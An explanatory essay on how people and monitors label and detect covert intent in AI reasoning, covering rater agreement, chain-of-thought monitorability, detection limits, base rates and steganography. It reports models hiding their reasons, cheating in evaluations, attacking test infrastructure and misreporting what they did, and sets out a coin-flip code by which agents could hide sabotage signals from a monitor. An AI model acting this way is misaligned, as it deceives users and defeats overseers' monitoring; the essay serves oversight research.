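| True ambiguity | The words fit a clumsy joke as well as an accusation | "Handle the known inputs directly" fits an honest plan as well as a fake repair | An "uncertain" label |

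Rules are a poor way to handle true ambiguity because they hide it from the agreement statistics without resolving it. If the guidelines told raters to flag every lookup table, two careful raters would have a kappa close to 1, but both would be wrong about every function that really needs only five dates.

Some instructions for labelling model reasoning let raters record doubt. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) asks people to judge whether a chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer, and offers "uncertain / cannot evaluate" as a third option. *SchemeArena* (2026), a test of scheming in AI agents, tells raters to mark ambiguous samples and explain what they are unsure about.

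SchemeArena's guide also has one label for reasoning that presents a misaligned goal as benign or necessary, and another, rated low or high confidence, for reasoning that obscures the goal. But raters must not assume any motive beyond the evidence in the sample. This rule is sensible because raters who guess at motives will guess differently, but it also means that a good enough rationalisation should get the same label as honest reasoning.

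### Agreement about model reasoning

In published studies, annotators often agree more about deception by models than about implicit hate. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists independently labelled 600 scenarios in which a model had written both a thought and a response. Kappa was 0.87 for the thoughts and 0.84 for the responses, but only 0.55 for responses about education. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three people classified an agent's behaviour in 24 runs of a game designed to measure deception. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, which by convention supports only tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement came from a few similar borderline cases, so a clearer classification rule might remove much of it.

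Both studies used situations designed to bring out deception, where raters know what to look for. Raters may do worse on thousands of ordinary traces, only a few of which contain a hidden plan.

People can also agree closely with each other and still have low accuracy. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influence later ones. They removed one earlier sentence at a time from solutions to simple maths problems and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, choosing each time which of four sentences had influenced a later one.

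Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer. On those questions, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time.

The study by Levy and colleagues is a poor guide to how well people recognise a plan to cheat. In one question, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and removing it mostly changed what the model turned to next. Few readers would think of that sentence as a reason for anything. But a label such as FaithCoT-Bench's "faithful" is a claim about causes inside the model, and the study gives good grounds to doubt that people can judge such causes just by reading, even when they agree with each other.

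### Legibility and coverage

One response is to ask raters about what is visible in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two scales. Legibility is whether the person who set the task could follow the text unaided. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to arrive at the model's answer. Clear German reasoning in reply to an English question scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

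The rater is a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ratings cover only difficult tasks that the evaluated model solved, because a model may not need to write out its reasoning for an easy task, and a confused attempt at a hard task reflects the model's ability more than its openness.

Emmons and colleagues did not check these ratings against a panel of people. Instead, they took a good solution to a chemistry problem and damaged it by hand, either by making the language more flowery and nonsensical or by deleting steps. They adjusted the rating prompt until the scores matched what they expected. Since they developed the prompt on these examples, the matching scores are weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

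Emmons and colleagues then automatically damaged a larger and more varied set of traces. Putting the text into a cipher or an invented language cut legibility scores from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0 and 50%. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage scores, though the remaining text often stayed legible. This shows that the rater can detect crude damage, but they acknowledge that they don't know all the ways real reasoning might become illegible or incomplete.

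Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. A different Gemini model used as the rater gave similar results, although both scores for Qwen3 235B fell to about 94%.

Neither scale measures intent, and Emmons and colleagues say that the scores do not show whether a chain of thought is faithful or whether a model is trying to evade a monitor. A trace could score 4 on both scales if it openly explains how to store the five dates and report the function as fixed, or if it gives an invented but complete justification for the lookup table. The scores indicate only whether a monitor has enough to read, so developers can treat a low score as a warning that it may not.

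### Two traces with the same cause

People who label tweets can rarely find out what the writer meant. AI researchers have an advantage because they can put the cause into the text and see what the model does with it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein for the scientists. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out. Some versions gave a mild reason, such as that pseudoscientists misuse Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, hatred of humans. With the extreme reason, the share of lists containing the expected item fell from over 99% to between 8% and 26%.

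When the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models' answers disclosed the extreme reason in 1% to 18% of cases and the mild one in 14% to 71%. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked even when the model had kept the item in its list.

Two traces from DeepSeek-R1 show how differently the same cause can appear. In both, the model had left Einstein out because of the inserted hatred of humans and was working out how to explain the omission. In the first, it wrote "I can't reveal that irrational bias", planned an academic-sounding excuse about dates, and added that "the user must never know". Raters would have little trouble agreeing that this trace carries hidden intent.

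In the second trace, the model described the omission as one perspective among several, and as a deliberate choice that would spark discussion about how people judge scientists. It planned to be respectful about Einstein and to concede that many people would include him. The passage contains no mention of a hidden reason, so someone who read only this part could reasonably think the model was defending an unusual list.

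The second trace is hard to label mainly because raters lack context. If they saw the whole conversation, they would find the inserted hatred a few paragraphs earlier, along with a remark that the user would not see the model's thoughts about leaving Einstein out.

Knowing the cause makes labelling much easier. Three people who could see the inserted reason labelled 500 of the models' explanations as disclosing it, making up another or being evasive. They agreed with an average kappa of 0.87. Most of the remaining disputes were about vague remarks, such as having "some concerns" about an item. Hao and colleagues used a language model to label the rest, and it matched the human majority on 93.6% of the sample.

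### A known cause is not a known intent

Hao and colleagues' raters only had to compare an explanation with a reason they could read. Judging whether the model intended to deceive anyone is harder. In the two DeepSeek examples, the instructions described the model's reasoning as private, and the inserted text presented leaving Einstein out as the model's own decision. A model that continues such a text may be following the role it was given rather than trying to deceive anyone.

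Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this problem affects most of the examples researchers use to test for deception. They study strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead also misleads, but by instinct, and a model can learn a similar reflex.

Smith and colleagues give the example of the loan model from the MONA study, which conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. The cause of its decisions is known, but they think it is unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it. The model might have planned to evade the monitor, or it might only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about one group. They expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow.

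Role-play also makes intent hard to judge. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which it was a secret service agent guarding a secure facility and the president asked it about a security breach. It falsely said that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When the researchers showed it prompts from MASK and asked who had probably written them, it often said an AI safety researcher.

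Apparent lies can also have other explanations. In an earlier version of another test, the prompt contained a question about viruses, a statement that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which looks like an attempt to mislead a dangerous user. But it then wrote that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which makes little sense if it was trying to deceive them.

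If we settle such cases by labelling a model deceptive only when its chain of thought states an intent to deceive, we label all unstated deception as honest. A detector that recognises only stated intent would then get a perfect score. It would flag the first of the two Einstein traces and pass the passage in the second. Smith and colleagues accept this labelling method for current models, as of 2025, when the plan is explicit.

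Constructed cases may also look different from natural ones. In Hao and colleagues' extreme version, the inserted hatred is written in capital letters and broken English. A monitor tuned on such traces could learn to spot capital letters, just as classifiers trained on SBIC could learn to spot Reddit jokes. Smith and colleagues suggest, among other workarounds, studying deception that occurs naturally, such as when agents exploit a flaw in a task, but they warn that it is often at least as hard to label because nobody controlled what led up to it. Tests that change a model's input and observe how its behaviour changes can help separate the possible explanations for that behaviour.

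### Labelling the action

UK AISI avoids much of this difficulty by not asking about intent. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it takes a shortcut to its goal through an action that is outside the scope of its task or forbidden by the rules. The institute says that the label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. This is what Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation, and raters mostly have to answer a question of fact.

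The cases also arose naturally, since nobody told the models to cheat. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution or attacked the system running the test. A configuration mistake made one test impossible to solve, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

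AISI used a language model to review the reasoning and actions in each run. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by checking it against cheating that people had identified. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

This kind of check can't reveal cheating that neither people nor the monitor would notice. Suppose that people find 50 cheating runs and the monitor flags 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. If it then correctly flags 80 of 1,000 new runs, we would estimate that 100 of them involved cheating. But if another 100 runs contained a trick too subtle for either to spot, the true number would be 200, and the hand-labelled cases couldn't be used to detect the difference. The estimated cheating rate is therefore best reported as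 a lower bound, provided that false alarms are rare enough not to inflate the count.

The results also show that labels taken from the models' own words would have missed much of the cheating, because the models often did not discuss it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or forbidden, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

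Some of those answers may have been honest, since AISI notes that models that described their actions as allowed might have misunderstood the rules. A person labelling the same run could be sure that the model had attacked the wrong machine but unable to tell from the transcript alone whether it knew that it shouldn't.

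## What limits how much any detector can catch?

Wrong labels limit the score a detector can get on a test, and overlap between guilty and innocent texts limits how well it can tell them apart. If guilty texts are rare, most alarms are false even when the detector is good. A skilled enough writer may also leave nothing in the text to find. A low benchmark score can come from some of these limits or from a weak detector, and the remedies differ.

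### Errors in the answer key

Suppose a test contains 1,000 reasoning traces and 15% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A perfect detector judges all 1,000 traces correctly, but 150 of its answers don't match the labels, so its measured accuracy is 85%. In general, if e is the share of wrong labels, a perfect detector's measured accuracy is 1 − e.

A detector with true accuracy a agrees with the key when both are right or both are wrong:

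measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 15% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.15), a detector that is right 90% of the time will score 78%. Someone who knows e can reverse the calculation and recover the 90%. If the label errors are random, a detector can score above 85% only by luck. If they follow a pattern, such as raters wrongly flagging a particular dialect, a detector can score higher by learning to make the same mistakes.

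Wrong labels distort F1 much more when guilty traces are rare. If 100 of the 1,000 traces are guilty, flipping 15% of the labels marks 15 guilty traces as innocent and 135 innocent ones as guilty, so the key lists 220 traces as guilty. The perfect detector flags the 100 traces that are actually guilty. Only 85 of those match the key, so its measured precision is 85%, its recall is 39% and its F1 is 0.53.

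More raters help if their mistakes are independent. If three raters each get 15% of the traces wrong, their majority label is wrong about 6% of the time, which raises the limit to 94%. This doesn't work if they all miss the same well-hidden plan, or if they disagree for lasting reasons. *When the Majority is Wrong*, by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, points out that the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the raters, so a majority vote can overrule the people best placed to judge whether it is offensive.

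### Toxicity scores after counting disagreement

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit to separate labellers' careless mistakes from their lasting differences of opinion. Between 4 and 10 people had judged whether each comment was toxic. In about 100,000 cases, the same person had labelled the same comment more than once.

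Gordon and colleagues call the label a person would give most often their primary label. If p is the probability that a given answer differs from it, two answers from the same person disagree with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

Annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments that 55–60% of them called toxic, so the estimated chance that any one label was a slip (p) was about 17.6%. The researchers used such estimates to remove likely slips from the tallies, then compared a classifier's decisions with each annotator's remaining opinion instead of the majority label.

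One toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 when it was scored against each person's judgment instead of the majority's. A hypothetical oracle that always gives the majority's answer, and so scores perfectly on the usual test, reached only 0.734, with a recall of 49%. If four in ten people find a comment toxic, the oracle labels it harmless and is counted as wrong for each of those four.

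The size of the drop depends on the method used to estimate the slips. A second method, which predicts each person's labels from those of similar people, gave the oracle an AUROC of 0.806. Under either method, the oracle does much better on less contested tasks. Its accuracy was 99.7% at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, but 62.6% at rating the credibility of news articles.

The oracle outputs only yes or no, so a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would score above 0.734 AUROC, although a platform would still have to keep or remove each comment for everyone. The limit rises further where people can have different settings. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that choosing a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86% per individual, compared with 22% for thresholds chosen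 by demographic group.

This remedy works better for a comment filter than for a monitor of model reasoning. A developer needs one policy on whether storing the five expected dates counts as cheating, and can write it into the labelling rules.

Labels for model reasoning have a different weakness. Raters probably miss covert intent more often than they wrongly report it, because they can overlook a well-hidden plan and mark the trace as innocent. If a detector then finds the plan, the detection counts as a false positive, so an improved detector can look worse than the one it replaces.

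### When guilty and innocent texts look the same

Even with perfect labels, no detector can separate two identical texts. Let P(x) be the share of guilty traces that consist of text x, and Q(x) the share of innocent ones. A detector in effect chooses a set of texts to flag. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the total of P over that set and its false positive rate (FPR) is the total of Q, so

TPR − FPR = the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all flagged texts

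This sum is largest when the detector flags exactly those texts that are more common among guilty traces than among innocent ones. Its maximum is the total variation distance (TV) between P and Q, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. So TPR ≤ FPR + TV for any detector.

Suppose that models fixing the date function write one of three sentences. A guilty model is one that fakes the repair.

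| What the model writes | Guilty | Innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handle the known inputs directly" | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| "Write a general conversion" | 10% | 40% | −30 |
| "Store the five answers so the tests pass" | 10% | 0% | +10 |

Adding the positive differences gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.30. A detector that flags the top and bottom sentences catches 90% of the guilty traces but also flags 60% of the innocent ones. One that flags only the bottom sentence has no false alarms but catches 10% of the guilty traces. A cleverer reader can't do better, because the same sentence can appear in both guilty and innocent traces.

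Now let the detector see the specification as well.

| What the detector sees | Guilty | Innocent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Handle the known inputs directly", other dates allowed | 80% | 6% | +74 |
| "Handle the known inputs directly", only five dates allowed | 0% | 54% | −54 |
| "Write a general conversion" | 10% | 40% | −30 |
| "Store the five answers so the tests pass" | 10% | 0% | +10 |

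TV rises to 0.84, and the best detector catches 90% with 6% false positives. The false positives are honest models that handle the five dates first and then write proper code for the rest. Showing the detector the finished function would clear these models and expose the guilty ones that promised a general conversion but didn't write one. TV would then be 1, because whether the repair is fake depends only on the code. If guilt depended on the model's motive, two models could write the same text and code for different reasons, and TV would stay below 1.

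Extra evidence can never lower this limit, since a detector can ignore it. But Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, mention work by Arike and colleagues in which real monitors often did better when they were given less information.

The same inequality appears in the debate over whether software can recognise AI-written text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that no detector's AUROC can exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, so a TV of 0.1 allows an AUROC of at most about 0.6. Others had taken this limit as evidence that detection was close to impossible. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector often has many texts from the same source, and that TV approaches 1 as the number of texts grows, provided the two distributions differ at all.

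Collecting many texts from the same model can help a detector catch covert intent that shows up as a habit, as when the loan model in the MONA experiment conveyed nationality through its tone. Suppose a biased model takes a doubtful tone in 55% of its summaries of English applicants, and a fair model in 45%. One summary gives a TV of 0.1 and is almost useless as evidence. If a detector counts the doubtful summaries among 100 independent ones from the same model, TV rises to about 0.68. Collecting texts helps much less against a model that sabotages one task in a thousand, because the other 999 traces may be ordinary.

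### Why a monitor can fall short of the limit

The overlap limit describes the best possible reader. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) derive a related limit for an ideal monitor that reads the CoT as well as the prompt. Reading the CoT raises its accuracy by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information between the CoT and the behaviour in question, given the prompt. The CoT therefore adds nothing if I is zero, and at most 20 percentage points if I is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits).

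Actual monitors fall short of the ideal one for two reasons, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap and elicitation error. An information gap means the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do. For example, it might read "Q the five, then K" and fail to predict that the model will write a lookup table. Elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even if it knew the output. It might predict the lookup table but still accept it as a proper repair.

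Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem at present, because models are not very good at hiding their reasoning in ordinary text. A more capable monitor, more computing time or a better prompt can reduce elicitation error. Reducing an information gap requires a monitor that better predicts the model it is watching. In theory, using the model as its own monitor removes the gap, though a model with covert intent might not report it.

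### A hundred guilty traces in a million

Suppose a company monitors a million traces, and 100 of them contain covert intent. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

The limit in this example is how many alarms people can deal with, not how many cases the detector can catch. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* finds that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms are also the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

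The same detector's alarms are much more reliable when the behaviour is common. If one trace in ten contained it, the detector would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. During the coding runs in which OpenAI's agent learned to trick its tests, cheating was common enough that false alarms mattered much less. Deliberate sabotage by a deployed model is presumably far rarer.

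Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because researchers fill them with harmful traces. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 and report the share of harmful traces a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. Even a 10% false alarm rate is high for a large deployment, since it would produce 100,000 false alarms per million harmless traces.

Small tests also can't establish the very low false positive rates that a deployment needs. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether three recent models could tell which of an agent's decisions a user ought to hear about. On 50 innocent samples per benchmark, their false positive rates ranged from 12% to 88%. Detecting misbehaviour is a different task, so these rates don't carry over directly. But even a monitor that raised no false alarms on 50 samples could plausibly have a false positive rate of up to 6%.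 Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 innocent traces without a false alarm.

Low alarm rates seem possible in practice. According to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent runs over about five months. Roughly 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers, and none triggered the highest level. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false positive rate at that level would have been about 0.01% or less. These counts don't show how much the monitor missed, and a monitor can always lower its alarm rate by missing more.

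### Adding a second reader

People usually respond to too many alarms by checking them again. Suppose the company sends all 10,089 alarms from the example to a second reader who also catches 90% of guilty traces and flags 1% of innocent ones. How much the second check helps depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes.

| Stage | Guilty traces still flagged | Innocent traces still flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
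|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reader | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second reader with independent errors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| After a second reader who repeats a fifth of the false alarms | 81 | about 2,000 | 4% |

If the two readers' errors are independent, the second reader reduces an unmanageable number of alarms to one that a small team could investigate. But it also wrongly clears nine guilty traces, and it cannot catch the ten that the first reader missed because it reads only the traces that the first one flagged. A person doing this second reading at five minutes per alarm would need about 840 hours.

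Using a language model as the second reader costs less, but it probably shares more of the first monitor's errors. The models that Wang and Song tested on hate speech, for example, often made the same mistakes. A second reader that looks at different evidence, such as the finished code, should be more useful than one that reads the same trace.

The company could keep all the alarms and change the order in which people review them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) takes this approach to alarms that are likely to be false, without changing the monitor's original decisions. This avoids discarding a real case automatically, but reviewers with limited time will still leave some alarms unread.

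Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. But as Pramod and colleagues note, nobody can recall data that an agent has already sent out, so waiting can make a correct alarm come too late.

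### Messages that no reader could detect

Some writers try to make guilty texts look like innocent ones. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) defines what complete success would require. In its scenario, two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every message they exchange. The warden knows how their hiding method works but doesn't have their shared secret key, and must decide whether each message is ordinary or contains something hidden.

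Let C be the distribution of ordinary messages and S the distribution of messages with hidden content. Cachin measures the difference between them by relative entropy:

D(C‖S) = the sum over all messages x of C(x) × log₂[C(x) / S(x)]

The method is perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when C and S are identical. The warden then does no better than guessing without looking. If D is small but not zero, a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner will still miss at least a share 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, or 93% when D is 0.1. D adds up across independent messages, so over 100 of them it reaches 10 and the minimum share missed drops to 0.1%.

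Some hidden messages can't be detected from the text alone, as a simple code shows. Suppose an AI agent normally begins half of its messages with "Let me look at the tests" and half with "I'll check the tests". It wants to tell a second agent whether to sabotage a task. The two share a secret list of coin flips, one for each message. On heads, the "Let me look" opening means yes and the other means no, and on tails the meanings swap. Each opening appears half the time, whatever the agent wants to convey. The second agent can read the answer, but a monitor without the list learns nothing about the hidden message from the text, however intelligent it is. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates the general requirement that messages with hidden content must have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones.

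The agents need a secret that the monitor lacks and precise control over how often they use each wording. If they reused the same coin flip for every message, a monitor could compare the openings with what the second agent did and work out the code. When a model writes only to itself, any key must be somewhere in its weights, its activations or the text. Unlike Cachin's warden, the developer has access to all of these, although finding the key might be impractical.

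Cachin also warns against reading too much into the mathematics. A message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key used only once) looks like a random string, so it is perfectly secure if ordinary messages are random strings too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange such strings. Security in practice depends on how well the model of ordinary messages fits real ones, and also on outside events. A remark about the sunshine may be common in general, but it looks odd to a warden who can see that it is raining.

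Nobody has a reliable description of ordinary model reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that the problem is circular. To learn what innocent reasoning looks like, a developer needs traces without hidden content, but choosing those traces requires the detector the developer is trying to build. Normal reasoning also differs a lot between models, so traces from one may be a poor guide to another.

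Ordinary euphemism is much less secure than Cachin's worst case. It has no secret key, so a moderator can learn the code words just as new members of the group do. The words can also be evidence of the speaker's views. In Henderson and McCready's example, "big pharma" made an informed listener more confident that the speaker opposed vaccines, whereas a perfectly hidden message would not have changed the listener's confidence. Euphemisms are hard to detect mostly because innocent people use the same words, and more context can reduce this overlap.

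### Which limits can move?

Cachin's result means that even a stronger reader can't detect a perfectly secure hidden message from the text alone. But a hidden message is useless unless it changes what the receiver does, so an overseer can also examine the receiver's behaviour.

The effect of rarity on false alarms is also permanent, but a developer can reduce it by monitoring only traces among which guilty ones are more common. Suppose that 10,000 of the million traces come from agents with access to important systems, and that these include 80 of the 100 guilty ones. Monitoring only those 10,000 would give 72 true alarms and about 99 false ones, without a second reader. The developer would then catch 72 guilty traces instead of 90. That might be worthwhile if the agents behind the 20 unmonitored guilty traces could do little damage, but not if the developer has misjudged which systems are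 important.

Many low scores are not caused by these limits. NV-Embed beat the best earlier method on DynaHate by more than nine points on the same texts and labels, so the earlier score was not the highest possible on that dataset.

Researchers can estimate the limit set by disagreement among labelers before they build a detector. Gordon and colleagues say that 1,000 examples may be enough if several people label each one. The overlap limit is harder to measure because two long reasoning traces are almost never identical and nobody can list how often each possible text occurs. A successful detector puts a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between guilty and innocent traces. If it catches 80% of guilty traces and flags 10% of innocent ones, and the labels are sound, the TV must be at least about 0.7. If a detector fails, the TV could still be anything up to 1, because a different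 detector might separate the two groups.

To demonstrate a limit on detection, researchers would have to find cases with and without covert intent that look identical to the monitor. Two traces that both contain only "handle the known inputs directly" would qualify, but the monitor might be able to tell them apart if it also had the specification.

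## What evidence besides the wording can a monitor use?

Besides the wording, a monitor can use a text's context, the writer's record, the writer's answers to follow-up questions, a model's internal activations, and how other agents respond to a message. Each of these has helped in at least one experiment. Context has helped less than one might expect, and the methods that find signals missing from the text require access to the model's internals or the ability to rerun the model.

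### Context and authors in abuse detection

The comment "Great argument!" is probably sarcastic if it answers someone who has just called another person stupid, even though it looks like praise on its own. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often such context matters on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They had two groups of crowd workers judge the toxicity of 250 randomly chosen comments. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the preceding comment and the discussion's title. The groups' verdicts differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Context made nine of these look toxic and four look harmless.

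The researchers then used 20,000 more comments to train and test classifiers. BERT classifiers that read only the comment had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.76, and those that also read the preceding comment scored between 0.73 and 0.75. Perspective's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when it received both comments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context made so little difference because so few comments depend on it. A classifier has few examples from which to learn to use context, and ignoring it barely hurts its performance. Also, only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test set contained about 30 toxic comments, and a modest gain could easily have been missed. Context should help most with coded insults, which are probably rare in random Wikipedia comments.

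Results on implicit hate are somewhat better. Brook and Markov (*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, 2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a neutral background note for each tweet in Latent Hatred. A classifier scored a macro-F1 of 0.75 when it received the tweet and the note as separate vectors, compared with 0.72 for the tweet alone. Appending the note to the tweet raised the score by only one point, perhaps because the notes were more than four times as long as the tweets. When Gemini rewrote the tweet to include the background, the score fell to 0.71. Some of the disappointing results on context may therefore come from how researchers supplied it to the classifier.

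Information about the author can help more. The detector in *CoSyn* (2023) combines a post with its conversation, the author's earlier posts and the author's links to other users. Its F1 on implicit hate averaged 56.0 over six datasets and fell to 48.7 when the researchers removed everything about the author.

In *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019) gave a text classifier one kind of information about each tweet's author, their position in the network of who follows whom on Twitter. This raised the classifier's F1 from 83.8 to 87.6 overall, and from 72.1 to 82.5 on sexist tweets. The tweets it newly caught included 'Just "her body" right?', which is hard to judge without knowing who wrote it or why.

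A second classifier, which used only the network and not the text of the tweets, had an F1 of 70.9 out of 100 on the sexist tweets, almost as good as the text classifier. This is impressive but worrying, because such a classifier judges people by their connections. It may also have learned to identify particular people. All 1,939 racist tweets came from five authors, and Mishra and colleagues spread them over ten test sets, so some authors must have appeared in both training and testing. On the racist tweets, the network alone was almost useless, with an F1 of 0.6.

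*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in Twitter replies. The content of the post being answered improved detection, but information about the accounts did not. However, the labels came from Perspective, which scores text, so it is not surprising that text features predicted them best.

### Context for a model's reasoning

A monitor of the date-function repair may need the user's instructions and the files the model read, as well as the specification and the finished code. Developers usually have these in their logs, whereas a moderator often has only an isolated post. But Brook and Markov's results, and the work that Pramod and colleagues mention, suggest that more information is not always better.

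A model's record of earlier runs is the counterpart of an author's history. The fairness objection is much weaker here, since looking more closely at a model doesn't punish an innocent person. But the record is also less informative than an author's history, because every run of a model uses the same weights, whereas Twitter has millions of authors, some far more hostile than others. If a model has faked 2% of its repairs, a monitor can't use that rate to choose which future repairs to check, because it applies equally to all of them.

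Breaking down the record of the model's past behaviour by situation would help. A developer might find that the model fakes 10% of repairs when the tests are hard to pass and almost none otherwise, and could then send the hard cases to a more expensive monitor. This approach would miss any kind of misbehaviour that has never come up before.

### Three ways to test what reasoning reveals

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) tests whether a monitor can predict a fact about the model's behaviour that the researchers can establish in another way, rather than asking raters whether a text looks suspicious. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds, in 24 environments.

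- Intervention tests change one thing in the model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question. If the change affects the answer, the monitor should be able to find evidence of it in the reasoning.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to detect which steps the model took. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, gives the example of physics questions that require particular theorems.
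- Outcome-property tests measure something about the model's output, such as whether its code exploits a flaw in the scoring. The monitor has to predict this from the reasoning or the actions.

OpenAI plots the results as "g-mean²", the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Yan and colleagues used the same product to score guard models. Suppose that a model fakes the date function in 40 of 100 runs, and that one monitor reads its reasoning while another sees only its actions. These figures are invented:

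| Monitor | Fakes caught | Honest runs cleared | Accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasoning | 30 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 84% | 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.68 |
| Sees only the actions | 12 of 40 | 57 of 60 | 69% | 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.29 |
| Clears every run | 0 of 40 | 60 of 60 | 60% | 0 × 1 = 0 |

The last monitor does nothing, yet its accuracy is only slightly lower than the second monitor's. Its product is zero, as it would be for a monitor that flagged every run. The monitor that sees only the actions scores barely above 0.25, the score for a coin toss.

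Intervention tests need a correction because a hint does not cause every answer that agrees with it. Suppose a model passes the tests in 30 of 100 runs on its own, and in 80 of 100 when it can open a file with the expected answers. The file accounts for at least 50 of the 80 passes, or 62.5%, but nobody knows which ones, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to find evidence of the file in all 80.

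*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share of passing runs that the monitor flags by the minimum share that the intervention must have caused, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 40 of the 80 passing runs would score 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. One that flags all 80 would score 1, so this measure also needs a count of false alarms.

### What the tests found

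In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. This advantage grew when the monitor itself reasoned for longer. Models that reasoned for longer were also generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power.

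However, monitorability was very low on at least one test, Scruples, which measures whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. OpenAI cautions that each test covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning and that models may recognise that they are being tested. The tests used models from 2025, and newer models leave less evidence in their reasoning.

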